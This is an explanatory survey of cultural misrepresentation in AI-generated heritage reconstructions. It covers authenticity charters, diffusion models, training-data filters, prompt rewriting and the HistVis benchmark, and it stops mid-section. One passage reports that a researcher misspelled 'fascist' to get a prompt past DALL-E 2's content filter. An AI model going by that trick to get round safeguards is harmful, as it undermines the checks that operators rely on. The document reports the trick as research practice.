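# Cultural misrepresentation in AI-generated reconstructions of heritage, and how their authenticity is assessed

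## Heritage reconstruction, authenticity and how image generators work

A generated reconstruction is an image, 3D model or video, made by generative AI, that shows a heritage object, place or practice as it was or is. People now use generators to restore a destroyed statue, furnish a palace room that no longer exists, or show a ritual that few outsiders have seen. Before generators, an illustrator or 3D modeller did this work by hand, often with an archaeologist correcting the drafts. A generator needs only a written description, and its output looks finished even if nobody has checked it.

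Professionals also use AI image and video generators. Bassi (2026), in *Pompeii victim's final moments recreated in shocking detail*, reported on an AI video of a man dying at Pompeii. The archaeologists behind it believe that he covered his head with a bowl to protect himself from volcanic debris. Il Bo Live's *AI e archeologia pubblica* (2026), from the University of Padua, describes how site surveys, 3D models and historical sources are turned into "cinematic" scenes for a wide public. Arzomand, Kalganova and Rustell (2026), in *HARF*, used generators to reconstruct the Western Buddha of Bamiyan, which the Taliban destroyed in 2001. Only some of what such images show rests on evidence. A skeleton and a bowl can support a claim about how a man died, but they are not evidence of the colour of his clothes, which a video has to show as well.

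AI-generated reconstructions of heritage can look convincing and still misrepresent a culture. Conservators were debating what counts as misrepresenting heritage well before generative models existed.

### Heritage and the meaning of authenticity

Tangible heritage consists of physical things such as monuments, buildings, sites and objects, while intangible heritage consists of what people do and know. UNESCO's 2003 convention, as quoted in Gifu City's *Path to being listed among UNESCO Intangible Cultural Heritage*, defines intangible heritage as the practices, expressions, knowledge and skills, with their associated objects and spaces, that communities "recognize as part of their cultural heritage", and describes it as "constantly recreated". A lost temple had, at least in principle, one form at a given date, and a researcher can look for traces of it. A living dance has no such fixed original,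 and its practitioners' current version is authentic even if they changed it last year.

Conservation doctrine at first tied authenticity to original material. The Venice Charter of 1964 ruled out rebuilding at excavated sites and allowed only the reassembly of surviving pieces. Early guidelines for the World Heritage List required a site to pass a test of design, materials, workmanship and setting. Japanese timber buildings, unlike stone ruins, fit that test badly because carpenters periodically take them apart, repair them and reassemble them.

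In November 1994, 45 experts met at Nara, in Japan, to widen the test of authenticity. *The Nara Document on Authenticity* (1994), which the International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS) publishes, bases judgements about heritage on how credible and truthful the sources of information are. It defines these as "all material, written, oral and figurative sources" that make it possible to know the heritage, its meaning and its history, so they include both excavation drawings and an elder's spoken account. The aspects to assess include form and materials, use and function, traditions and techniques, setting, and "spirit and feeling".

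The experts also held that judgements about value, and about which sources are credible, may differ between cultures and even within one. They concluded that fixed criteria could not settle authenticity and that people must judge heritage within its cultural context. Herb Stovel, who co-edited the final text, added a suggestion to avoid "mechanistic formulae or standardized procedures" in such judgements. Scoring generated images with a single automatic number is hard to reconcile with that advice.

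This flexibility makes authenticity a vague concept. Christoph Brumann found that it remains underdetermined at UNESCO's World Heritage Committee, where delegates lack clear guidelines and go by "what feels authentic". He quotes a Greek delegate who complained in 1998 that the word means nothing of value unless the speaker specifies it. The Nara approach does provide a usable definition for images, by which an image is authentic to the extent that its content rests on sources the culture concerned judges credible and truthful.

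### Charters for computer visualisation

The Nara experts had real sites in mind. Computer renderings add a difficulty, because a wall copied from a survey and a wall that somebody guessed at look equally solid on the screen. In March 2006, scholars who worked with 3D models circulated a first draft of rules to address this, the London Charter. The current version dates from February 2009. Under the charter's *Principle 4*, makers should tell users whether a visualisation represents the existing state of a site, a restoration from evidence or a hypothetical reconstruction, and how uncertain it is. They should also publish their paradata (the record of the evidence, choices and guesses behind the result) and a complete list of their sources.

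The London Charter's *Glossary* defines paradata as information about "human processes of understanding and interpretation of data objects". For example, a modeller might paint the upper room of a Roman house red because excavators found red plaster in the room below. The plaster is a source, and a note explaining why the modeller inferred the upper room's colour from it is paradata. Colleagues who read the note can dispute the inference, but without it they could mistake the red wall for something excavators found.

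Archaeologists adapted these rules in the Seville Principles, which ICOMOS (2017) endorsed at its General Assembly in New Delhi. *The Principles of the Seville Charter* (Lopez-Menchero and Grande, 2011) presents an earlier draft. It says viewers should be able to tell surviving remains from rebuilt and virtual parts, and to see the different levels of accuracy in a reconstruction. Makers should not show only a site's years of splendour, or fill it with new-looking buildings and "people who look like models". Systematically showing lifeless cities and dead landscapes is also a historical falsehood, according to the draft. The draft distinguishes virtual reconstruction, which recovers a building or object, from virtual recreation, which also includes the surroundings, customs and "general cultural significance" of a site. Someone who prompts an image generator for a ritual is requesting something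 close to a recreation, which is more demanding than a reconstruction.

Compliance with these guidelines is voluntary. *Project to Operationalize the Seville Principles* (Frischer and Bendicho, 2025) proposed a project register, peer review and a Seal of Compliance, so that the public could tell source-based reconstructions from artistic or speculative ones. The meaning of "authenticity" had also changed between Nara and Seville. In the Seville draft, it mainly means keeping the real apart from the conjectural. A modeller could mark every guess by colour and still arrange a shrine's offerings in an order that no worshipper would accept.

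### From a prompt to a picture

Many text-to-image models work by diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, a sampler starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step.

A network called a text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers, known as its embedding. CLIP, one such encoder, was trained by OpenAI on images and captions from the web. The program also generates a block of random numbers, $z_T$. In the design that *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) summarises, this block is in a latent space, a compressed format in which a small grid of numbers represents a full-size image. Using this format greatly reduces the computing needed.

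At each denoising step $t$, the model takes the current block $z_t$ and the embedding $c$ and predicts the noise in the block, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$. The sampler uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner block, $z_{t-1}$. The prompt influences every step through cross-attention layers, which connect its words with regions of the emerging image (*Steering Away from Memorization*, 2026). After the last step, a decoder expands the clean block into pixels.

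A technique by the name of classifier-free guidance strengthens the pull of the prompt. The model makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines them:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values make the pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less.

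Newer models increasingly use flow matching. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) explains this as learning a velocity field, which gives a direction of travel at each point between noise and image, along a straighter path that needs fewer steps. Other systems build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Some systems rewrite the user's prompt before generating the image, so the encoder may receive words that the user never typed. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) noted in *CulturalFrames* that Google's Imagen 3 does this by default.

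The resulting picture is a sample from $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of images $x$ given the text $c$, in the notation of *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). A different starting block gives a different picture from the same prompt, and users can fix the block with a number called the seed. No step involves looking up an excavation report or asking a priest. If the prompt doesn't specify the shape of a cup, the model still gives it a shape that its training made likely.

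Paradata are therefore hard to supply. Arzomand and colleagues archived the seed, guidance scale and compositing logic for each image, and they recorded the statue's facial features, which had eroded long before 2001, as indeterminate. Such a record helps others repeat the work, but it doesn't explain why a fold of the robe falls where it does. No person decided that, and the London Charter's definition of paradata covers only human interpretation.

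### Four levels of cultural semantic alignment

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GatheringSense* that generators used for heritage often lack "cultural semantic alignment". The term refers to whether the objects, arrangements and acts in an image carry the meaning they have for the culture named. They studied the Chinese literati gathering, at which scholars wrote poetry, painted, made music and played games under fairly strict rules of seating and turn-taking. At the best-known one, held at the Orchid Pavilion in 353 CE, guests drank and composed poems beside a winding stream. In the traditional account, cups of wine floated down the water, and a guest had to compose a verse when a cup stopped in front of him.

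A picture of that scene first needs the right objects, such as robes of the period, brushes, ink, paper and wine cups. A teapot or a high-backed chair would be an anachronism, since both came into use in China centuries later. Objects can also come from the wrong culture. In the scoring instructions of *CultureCLIP* (2025), an example image of the Mexican Day of the Dead with marigolds, skull paintings and Chinese joss paper scores 1 out of 5. The same scene with candle altars instead of joss paper scores 5.

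An image of the Orchid Pavilion gathering could show every object correctly but seat the guests around a banquet table, with the stream as a view behind them. It would pass a check against a list of objects, but the arrangement would be wrong because the cups floating down the stream could not reach the guests.

Even when an image places the guests on the bank, it can still misrepresent what they do. If everybody writes at once while servants pour the wine, the image shows drinking and poetry but not the rule that connects them. Turn-taking is hard to show in a single image, and video does not necessarily solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues also generated clips of pitch-pot, a game in which guests throw arrows into a vessel, and found that the AI could not depict it accurately. They described the game as both culturally unfamiliar and physically dynamic.

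Finally, an image of the Orchid Pavilion gathering can show the right cups, bank and turns but miss the event's meaning. Wang Xizhi's preface to the gathering's poems sets the pleasure of company beside the transience of human feeling, but the image may come across as a rowdy drinking party or, with enough mist and candlelight, as a religious rite.

A reconstruction can succeed at a higher level despite errors at a lower one. An ink painting with a cup from the wrong century might convey the mood of the gathering better than a photorealistic scene with accurate cups. But the higher levels are harder to check. An assessor can often check the shape of a cup in a museum catalogue, but judging meaning requires someone who knows the practice, and two such people may disagree. Zhou and colleagues, drawing on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, argue that most people can recognise the elements of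 an unfamiliar practice and enjoy how it looks, but struggle to grasp its rules and values without taking part. An ordinary viewer is therefore more likely to notice a wrong object than a wrong act.

### Accuracy and perceived authenticity

Researchers measure parts of authenticity under several names. Nayak and colleagues use faithfulness, cultural appropriateness, cultural alignment and expectation alignment. They separate explicit expectations, which the prompt states, from implicit ones, which follow from the cultural context. In their example, an image of a bride and groom exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding may show exactly what the prompt describes but leave out the sacred fire or the officiating priest. *CultureCLIP* has a score for "cultural fidelity", and participants in *Where Culture Fades* (2025) rated "Cultural Semantic Relevance" from 1 to 5. These measures are not interchangeable,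 since the wedding image could score high for faithfulness to the prompt and low for appropriateness. A result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question the raters answered.

Perceived authenticity is a viewer's sense that an image is genuine, whether or not it is accurate. It can overlap with accuracy, and *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) treats unstated cultural details as important for perceived authenticity. Culture Unbound's *Digital Cultural Heritage, AI, and Authenticity* (2026) points out that the authority and credibility of the institutions and experts involved also affect how authentic people think a digital replica is. A museum's name under an image can therefore make the same image more convincing. Arzomand and colleagues call the distance between visual plausibility and historical authenticity a "credibility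 gap".

Accuracy also differs from authenticity in the conservators' sense. If the Pompeii video happens to show the man's clothes in their true colour, it is accurate on that point, but the colour is authentic only if some source supports it. Nobody can now look at the clothes, which is a good reason to ask about sources. Lopez-Menchero and Grande recommended visitor studies as the most appropriate way to evaluate visualisations for the general public, but insisted that rigour, not spectacle, should decide their final quality. These two tests can give opposite results, because visitors can report whether a scene convinced them, but few could tell whether the cups were right.

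## Explanations of why image generators lose cultural meaning

An image generator can show a guest holding the wrong cup for several reasons. Its developers may have trained it on few pictures of the right cup, or on pictures whose captions didn't name it. A filter may have removed those pictures from the training data. The text encoder may not have distinguished the cup's name from a more common one, the sampling process may have favored the most typical cup, or another program may have rewritten the prompt before the generator received it. These causes are hard to separate because a finished image doesn't show which one produced the error. For most of them, the evidence is still indirect. Prompt rewriting is the exception, since researchers have compared images made with and without it while keeping everything else the same.

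### Web data and captions

Image generators learn from pictures posted online and whatever text came with them. The best-documented collection is LAION-5B, a set of 5.86 billion image-text pairs that the non-profit LAION compiled from archived web pages. The texts are mostly "alt text", the short description that a website attaches to an image for people who use screen readers, or in case the image fails to load.

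Captions like "Temple in Kyoto" are enough for a travel blog, but a model can learn little about culture from them. They omit which hall the picture shows, when carpenters last rebuilt it and what the woman with the ladle is doing. A model trained on thousands of pictures captioned this way can learn what a ritual looks like without learning its order or purpose. The part of LAION-5B used to train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open image generators, also had only English captions, so it excluded pictures that Japanese or Tamil speakers had carefully described in their own languages.

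This explanation is inferred from how training works. Testing it would require training two generators on the same pictures with different captions and comparing their cultural errors. Outsiders can't even inspect the training data for most current models, because developers have become cautious about disclosing it.

### Filtering by predicted beauty

Developers also discard many images before training. One common tool, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, uses an image's CLIP embedding to predict how highly people would rate the image on a scale of 1 to 10. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5, and Stability AI pretrained the first Stable Diffusion models on that selection.

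Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the predictor. They examined LAION's filtered dataset and also ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose images are mostly of modern Western art. They paid most attention to scores of 6.5 and above, which researchers often treat as the mark of a high-quality image. Only 177 of the Metropolitan's images got that far, among them 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. These are the scores that Taylor and colleagues report for six of the museum's 19 departments:

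| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas, and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

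Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze", which judges art by white, Western tastes. The table only partly supports that. Greek and Roman art, which Western museums have prized for centuries, has the lowest median, and European sculpture scores barely higher than African art. Much of the difference seems to come from the medium, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, because the predictor favours flat, realistic pictures of landscapes, cities and people over photographs of objects. On WikiArt, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of cityscapes, scored 6.5 or more, compared with one of 762 by Picasso.

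A bias against photographs of objects is a problem for heritage because photographs of vessels, tools and carvings are some of the best evidence of what people used. Applying LAION's cut-off of 4.5 to the Greek and Roman department would remove more than half of its images.

In their audit, Taylor and colleagues also pieced together the scores' origins from code repositories, a blog post and an unlisted video. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone, and chose its design and the weighting of its training data largely by his own taste. About 60% of the training images came from an English-language photography contest site, along with its members' votes. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the rest were images containing logos, rated by 18 LAION volunteers. The predictor therefore mainly reflects the taste of English-speaking hobby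 photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

The filter's preferences are well established, but its effect on generators is not, because the audit didn't compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. The caption results also complicate this explanation, since images whose captions mentioned Asian or African people were more likely to reach a score of 6.5 than those mentioning Europeans, perhaps because people seldom write "European" when captioning pictures of Europeans.

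### The text encoder and the language of the prompt

A text encoder such as CLIP gives each prompt a position in a many-dimensional space, close to the images that appeared with similar words in training. It needs many examples to place a name well. The Chundan Vallam is a long snake boat that crews race in Kerala. Few people would know it even in the neighbouring state of Tamil Nadu, according to *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026). The encoder must still place the name somewhere, and if that is near "canoe" or "dragon boat", the generator will probably draw one of those. Replacing a particular object, place or practice with a generic type is called flattening. This explanation is plausible, but it remains an inference until somebody measures where the encoder places such names and shows that moving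 them changes the picture.

The evidence on the language of the prompt is more direct. Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, gave six generators up to 200 concepts, such as "wedding", "king" and "food", in up to ten languages. They signalled the culture by translating the whole prompt or just the concept, by naming the nationality in English ("Russian food"), or by adding a meaningless string in another alphabet to the English prompt. They used CLIP and a model that answers questions about images to identify the culture shown. Fifteen people also judged a sample of 1,728 images, and their majority answer matched the intended culture 74.4% of the time.

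The culture shown changed with the language of the prompt, even when the concept stayed the same. In one example, adding a single Arabic, Russian or German letter to "a photo of a king" changed the king in the image. Images for Hindi, Arabic and Greek prompts also tended to look more ancient, and those for English and Russian more modern. A museum that prompts in two languages could therefore unintentionally get images with different degrees of "pastness".

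The type of encoder seemed to matter too. AltDiffusion's encoder learned to represent translations of the same word similarly, while Stable Diffusion's was only trained on data that included several languages. Stable Diffusion's images matched the intended culture more closely than any other in all ten languages, whether the prompt was translated or named the nationality in English. AltDiffusion's images did so for 80% of the languages with one type of prompt and 50% with the other. When AltDiffusion failed on translated prompts, its images always looked American or German.

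Ventura and colleagues suggest that an encoder erases cultural differences when it represents translations similarly. This is a hypothesis, because the two generators differ in more than their encoders. They also conclude that naming the nationality in English can compensate for the encoder, but the sentence reporting AltDiffusion's figures attributes the 50% to that type of prompt, which would be evidence against their conclusion.

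The scores in this study measure how recognisably Russian an image is, not its cultural fidelity, meaning how well it matches the record or living practice of the culture named. A stereotyped image can score well because stereotypes are very recognisable. Studies across languages are also still rare. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) note in *SoS* that earlier work on cultural stereotypes in generated images used prompts in only one language.

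### How guidance favours the typical

Classifier-free guidance exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes, and more so at a higher guidance scale $w$. In terms of probabilities, it is roughly like drawing images from

$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\left[\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right]^{w}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ without a prompt and $p(x \mid c)$ is its probability with prompt $c$.

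Suppose a model has learned two ways to draw a Japanese temple. When prompted for one, it draws a red pagoda 60% of the time and a plain wooden hall 40% of the time. Without a prompt, it draws both equally often. At a guidance scale of $w$, the ratio of pagodas to halls is $(0.6/0.4)^w = 1.5^w$. Pagodas make up 60% of the temples at $w = 1$, 77% at $w = 3$, and 95% at $w = 7.5$, a common default for Stable Diffusion. The model can still draw the wooden hall, but a user who generates ten images may never see one.

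Guidance also favours distinctive features. Plain wooden halls look like many other buildings, so the model might draw them twice as often as pagodas when it has no prompt. The ratio of pagodas to halls then becomes $0.5 \times 3^w$, which still gives 60 to 40 at $w = 1$, but 93% pagodas at $w = 3$. The result is close to a stereotype, because the features that set a culture apart appear more often and its ordinary ones less often.

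Stronger guidance is well known to make images less varied. The claim that it removes the less typical forms of a culture in particular is an inference from the formula, which real samplers follow only approximately. Researchers could test this fairly easily by running the same prompts and seeds at several guidance scales and asking specialists to count the variants.

### Prompt rewriting

Many commercial systems use a language model to rewrite prompts. Users typically can't switch this off, and the web versions don't show them the new text. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image 1.5. The researchers wrote 280 descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a living room". They submitted each one in English without a place, then in translation with a place added,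 for 31 pairings of language and place.

GPT-Image depicted "a lawyer in Finland" in front of snow-dusted buildings with a Finnish flag motif. DALL-E 3 included the Sydney Opera House and a koala in its image of an Australian opposition politician. It depicted "a person doing sports in Egypt" as a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids behind, in "an inspiring scene that blends wellness, heritage, and natural beauty".

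As that last phrase shows, rewriting adds mood as well as objects. In a prompt about the past, the default mood could well be nostalgia, but this audit doesn't measure how often that happens. Its prompts weren't historical, and Urman and colleagues removed generic praise such as "charming" and "breathtaking" before counting words.

They measured flattening as the average of the share of added words that are distinctive of the place and the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic contexts scored highest, with words like "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appearing in nearly every prompt, whatever the topic. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. Rewriting changed prompts for the Middle East and North Africa much more than those for the United States, but the flattening scores don't fit a simple division between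 the West and everywhere else.

Urman and colleagues then tested whether prompt rewriting causes flattening. They gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two open generators that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, with all settings the same. A vision-language model described the images. Rewriting raised the average flattening score from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with Flux. Kangaroos for Australia, pubs for Britain and marigolds for India became distinctive only with the rewritten prompts.

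That is good evidence that rewriting prompts causes stereotyped images. The main experiment covers one rewriting model and four English-speaking countries, and a smaller experiment on Switzerland also suggests this. But some stereotypes were already in the generators or their encoders, because the two generators put bindis, dhotis and curry in images of India even with the original prompts.

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports that removing system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give to a language model inside a generator, significantly reduced the share of words tied to demographic bias. The paper studied demographic bias such as gender stereotyping, not heritage, but it also traces bias to text that users never wrote.

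### Accounts from the humanities

Offert (2023), in *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)*, argues that image generators tie each period to the media that recorded it. In his deliberately polemical summary, the recent past is black and white and the distant past is made of marble. He asked DALL-E 2 for a colour photo of a fascist parade in 1935, misspelling "fascist" to get past a filter. The image looked like an early Kodachrome slide, with strong reds and otherwise muted colours, although he hadn't asked for that. He found the period look very hard to remove in both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Prompts for specific events failed differently. "Tank Man, 1989" produced a soldier looking proudly at a tank instead of the protester who blocked a column of tanks in Beijing.

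In *The Anachronism Machine*, Baron (2025) argues that image generators produce anachronisms because they blend documents and fiction without regard for where or when each came from. Asked for a still from archival footage, ChatGPT produced an image of a crowd in a vaguely European city, with a straw hat, several skullcaps and what might be a keffiyeh. Whether viewers notice such an error depends on what they already know.

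Roland Meyer makes a similar point in inside-it.ch's *Wie generative KI unser Bild der Geschichte verändert* (2026), but emphasizes present-day taste more. He describes a German exhibition that used AI images to make women scientists visible. It showed the botanist and geneticist Elisabeth Schiemann as a generic young woman dancing down a Berlin street, who hardly resembled her in the surviving photographs. *Patterns of Pastness* (Purschke, 2025), the announcement of a lecture by Meyer, calls image generators "structurally nostalgic" because they make new images from old ones. In *Diffused History*, McKim (2026) argues that generators turn architectural history into style, and that the resulting "generic pastness" suits both luxury renders and reactionary city-building.

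These explanations overlap, but they lead us to expect different results. Suppose someone asks for an image of a street in Cairo in 1890. If Offert is right, the image should look like a photograph of that time, probably in sepia. If Baron is right, it should mix clothes and vehicles from several decades. If McKim is right, the street should have an old-city look that could equally suit another city or century. If Meyer is right, the people should be attractive by social media standards. One image could have all of these traits, but researchers can count each separately, and controlled tests have measured the style defaults.

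A company's deliberate intervention explains some of the most striking examples better than the contents of the archive do. In February 2024 Google's Gemini responded to a request for a German soldier of 1943 with four figures in Nazi-like uniforms, including a Black man and an East Asian woman. Baron treats this as anachronism, but also thinks Google had programmed Gemini to vary the people it showed. DALL-E 2 rendered the ancient sculpture *Laocoön and His Sons* as a serene Black family, and Offert attributes their race to OpenAI's attempt to reduce bias.

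### Human stereotypes and possible cures

People can misrepresent heritage in these ways too. The Seville draft's warning against showing only a site's years of splendour was about the work of human modellers. Taylor and colleagues point out that the Metropolitan Museum's department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania is a remnant of the colonial category of "primitive art". Offert acknowledges that people also find it hard to picture the past differently from how surviving media show it, and Baron acknowledges that forgery is an old practice.

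The reply is right about where many of the stereotypes come from, but it doesn't show that generators merely pass them on, since in the rewriting experiment the software added stereotypes to prompts that had none. Urman and colleagues didn't give their prompts to human illustrators, so their results can't show whether generators or illustrators would use more stereotypes, such as kangaroos. It is clearer that a generator's mistakes are harder to correct. If an illustrator covers Helsinki in snow in July, an editor can ask why, but someone using a generator's website can't see the rewritten prompt that added the snow.

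Better prompts or data have also been proposed as a fix. Prompts help when users know what is missing, but most people who want a picture of an unfamiliar ritual don't. The standard advice to name the nationality, which Ventura and colleagues recommend, can also backfire. In the systems that Urman and colleagues audited, naming the place introduced the snow and the pyramids.

Better data is more promising, and the rewriting step is probably even easier to change because it doesn't require retraining the image model. Baron thinks that AI could produce useful historical knowledge from a limited, well-defined dataset, such as recorded interviews with a single Holocaust survivor. Offert's conclusion that in these models the past "can never be actualized" therefore looks too strong. It is based on a handful of images from 2022 systems, and much of the misrepresentation since traced to a cause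 comes from design choices that companies could reverse.

However, better data is of limited help when there is no visual record of the subject from its own time. For example, no picture made at the Orchid Pavilion gathering of 353 survives, and the well-known paintings of it date from centuries later. A generator trained on all of them would learn how later painters imagined the scene, including any mistakes they made in details such as the cups.

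## Controlled tests of how models depict the past

In a controlled test, researchers change one part of a prompt, keep the rest the same and measure how the images differ. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić built a dataset called HistVis for such tests in *Synthetic History* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

The study paired each of 100 activities, such as praying, cooking dinner and listening to music, with ten periods: the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st, and the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. Every prompt has the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]". Three open generators, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1 Schnell, each produced ten images for each of the 1,000 prompts, or 30,000 in all. If the images of someone praying in the 17th century differ consistently from those for the 1950s, the difference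 must come from what the model associates with the period.

All three generators date from 2023 or 2024, so the results don't necessarily hold for current ones.

### Default styles

None of the prompts specified a style. To see which styles the models used, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić trained a classifier on pictures from WikiArt to recognise drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs. They identified monochrome photographs separately by measuring colourfulness. The classifier correctly labelled about 90% of the WikiArt pictures it hadn't been trained on.

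Their first measure, Visual Style Dominance (VSD), is the share of the most common style among the images that model $m$ made for period $t$:

$$\mathrm{VSD}(m,t) = \max_s P_m(s \mid t)$$

Here $P_m(s \mid t)$ is the proportion of those images that the classifier assigned to style $s$. SDXL made 1,000 images for the 17th century, and its score was 0.93 with engraving as the dominant style, so about 930 of the 1,000 looked like engravings. (An appendix puts the count at 947.) With six possible styles, an even mix would score 0.17. The table gives the dominant style and its score as a percentage:

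| Period | SDXL | SD3 | FLUX.1 Schnell | SDXL, asked for photorealism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | engraving, 93% | painting, 86% | painting, 88% | engraving, 83% |
| 18th century | engraving, 89% | painting, 79% | painting, 84% | engraving, 80% |
| 19th century | engraving, 61% | painting, 64% | painting, 58% | engraving, 51% |
| 1910s | monochrome, 73% | monochrome, 82% | monochrome, 75% | painting, 78% |
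| 1930s | monochrome, 73% | monochrome, 79% | monochrome, 77% | painting, 51% |
| 1950s | monochrome, 66% | monochrome, 54% | monochrome, 50% | illustration, 82% |
| 1990s | illustration, 50% | photograph, 96% | photograph, 95% | illustration, 56% |

These numbers support much of what Offert argued from a few examples. All three models depicted the early 20th century in black and white. His remark about a distant past made of marble remains untested, because HistVis starts in the 17th century and has no category for sculpture.

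The last column shows an attempt to override the defaults. The new prompts asked SDXL for "a photorealistic image", and a negative prompt (text that the sampler steers away from) discouraged black and white. Engravings still dominated the images of all three early centuries. Someone who asks SDXL for a photorealistic 18th-century kitchen should therefore expect an engraving about four times in five. For the 1910s and 1930s, the monochrome look became less common, but paintings replaced it rather than colour photographs. The test covered one rewording on one model, so it doesn't show that prompting can never work.

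De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić accept that a default style is not a factual error. An engraving might even be the more honest choice for the 17th century, since nobody will mistake it for a photograph of the event. But people could mistake it for a surviving print from the period, which is the kind of confusion the London Charter was meant to prevent.

### Finding anachronisms

The second measure concerns anachronisms. GPT-4o first read each prompt, without seeing any image, and listed things that a generator might wrongly include. For a person listening to music in the 18th century, its list included audio devices. It listed about nine things per prompt and wrote a yes-or-no question for each, such as whether the person is using headphones or a smartphone. Three models that can answer questions about pictures (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B) then answered these questions for the images,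 and an anachronism counted if at least two of them answered yes.

SD3 did worst, with at least one anachronism identified by the vote in about 20% of its 19th-century images and 25% of its 1930s images. The rate for FLUX.1 was 12–13% in every century, and for SDXL it was under 5%. Clothing was the most frequent anachronism, but the errors also included a laptop in the 1930s and a vacuum cleaner in the 19th century.

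SDXL's low rate may reflect its visual style rather than a better representation of history. It drew most of its early scenes as engravings, and pictures that imitate old prints are probably less likely to include plastic and electronics. Comparing the models within a single style would test this.

The wording of the prompts also affects the rates. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić describe the activities as timeless, but the list includes "communicating using a device", "navigating using a device" and "closing a register after a sale". A smartphone in a 17th-century scene is still a mistake, since the model could have shown a compass, but the prompt makes that mistake more likely. A list with fewer such activities would probably have produced lower rates.

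They also report a "severity" for each type of anachronism, which measures how regularly it recurs, not how bad it is. As written, the formula divides the number of images that contain the item by the number of prompts for which GPT-4o proposed it. Each prompt has ten images, so an item that appears in all ten images for its only prompt would score 10, yet no score in the appendix exceeds 1. For SD3 in the 17th century, the appendix gives ironing equipment a severity of 1.0 and a frequency of 0.25%. That frequency makes sense only as a share of the 4,000 images that SD3 made for the 17th to 20th centuries, where it equals the ten images produced by the single ironing prompt. As a share of one century's 1,000 images, it would equal 2.5 images. The severity scores therefore seem to be divided by the number of images rather than prompts, and the frequencies are a quarter of what the published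 formula would give for one century.

To check the three-model vote, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić asked crowd workers whether each of 1,800 SD3 images contained an anachronism. Three workers judged each image, giving 5,400 answers, but removing unreliable workers left only 2,040, so at most 680 images kept all three answers. Agreement between workers, corrected for chance, was 0.63 (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect). The three-model vote matched the human majority 75% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4o alone.

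*Synthetic History* doesn't report how many images people flagged, so it is unclear whether 75% agreement is good. If they flagged one in five, a program that always answered "no" would agree with them 80% of the time. If they flagged half, that program would agree only 50% of the time, and 75% would be a respectable result.

*AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three vision models on 1,600 real photographs taken in eight countries between 1870 and 1929, each with one modern object inserted, such as a golf cart or a helicopter. It asked the models whether the object was there and, separately, whether the scene was consistent with the country and period. When GPT-4o had noticed the object, it rejected the scene 73.8% of the time. The figure was 35.3% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 22.8% for Llama 3.2 11B, which usually detected the golf cart but still accepted the scene.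 For people, it was 88.9%.

This is less damaging to HistVis than it sounds, because many of its questions ask about particular objects, which all three models were fairly good at spotting. It is a bigger problem for vague questions, such as whether the clothing or surroundings look modern, where a model has to judge the period itself. The three models disagreed mainly on such questions. Some newer models do better, with two versions of Gemini 2.5 rejecting more than 91% of the scenes in which they had noticed the object.

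The HistVis prompts name no culture or place, a problem that better judges wouldn't solve. Two people sharing a meal in the 17th century might use chopsticks in Beijing but not in Paris, so neither showing chopsticks nor leaving them out can count as a mistake. The test can only catch things that existed nowhere at the time. It can't measure cultural fidelity, and it doesn't cover how objects are arranged or what people do with them.

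### Who should appear in images of the past

The third measure compares the people in the images with an estimate of who would plausibly have been there. The program FairFace labelled each face as male or female and assigned it to one of seven racial groups. GPT-4o estimated the proportion of each gender and racial group for each activity and period. If 80% of the faces in a set are male and GPT-4o's estimate is 60%, men are overrepresented by 20 percentage points.

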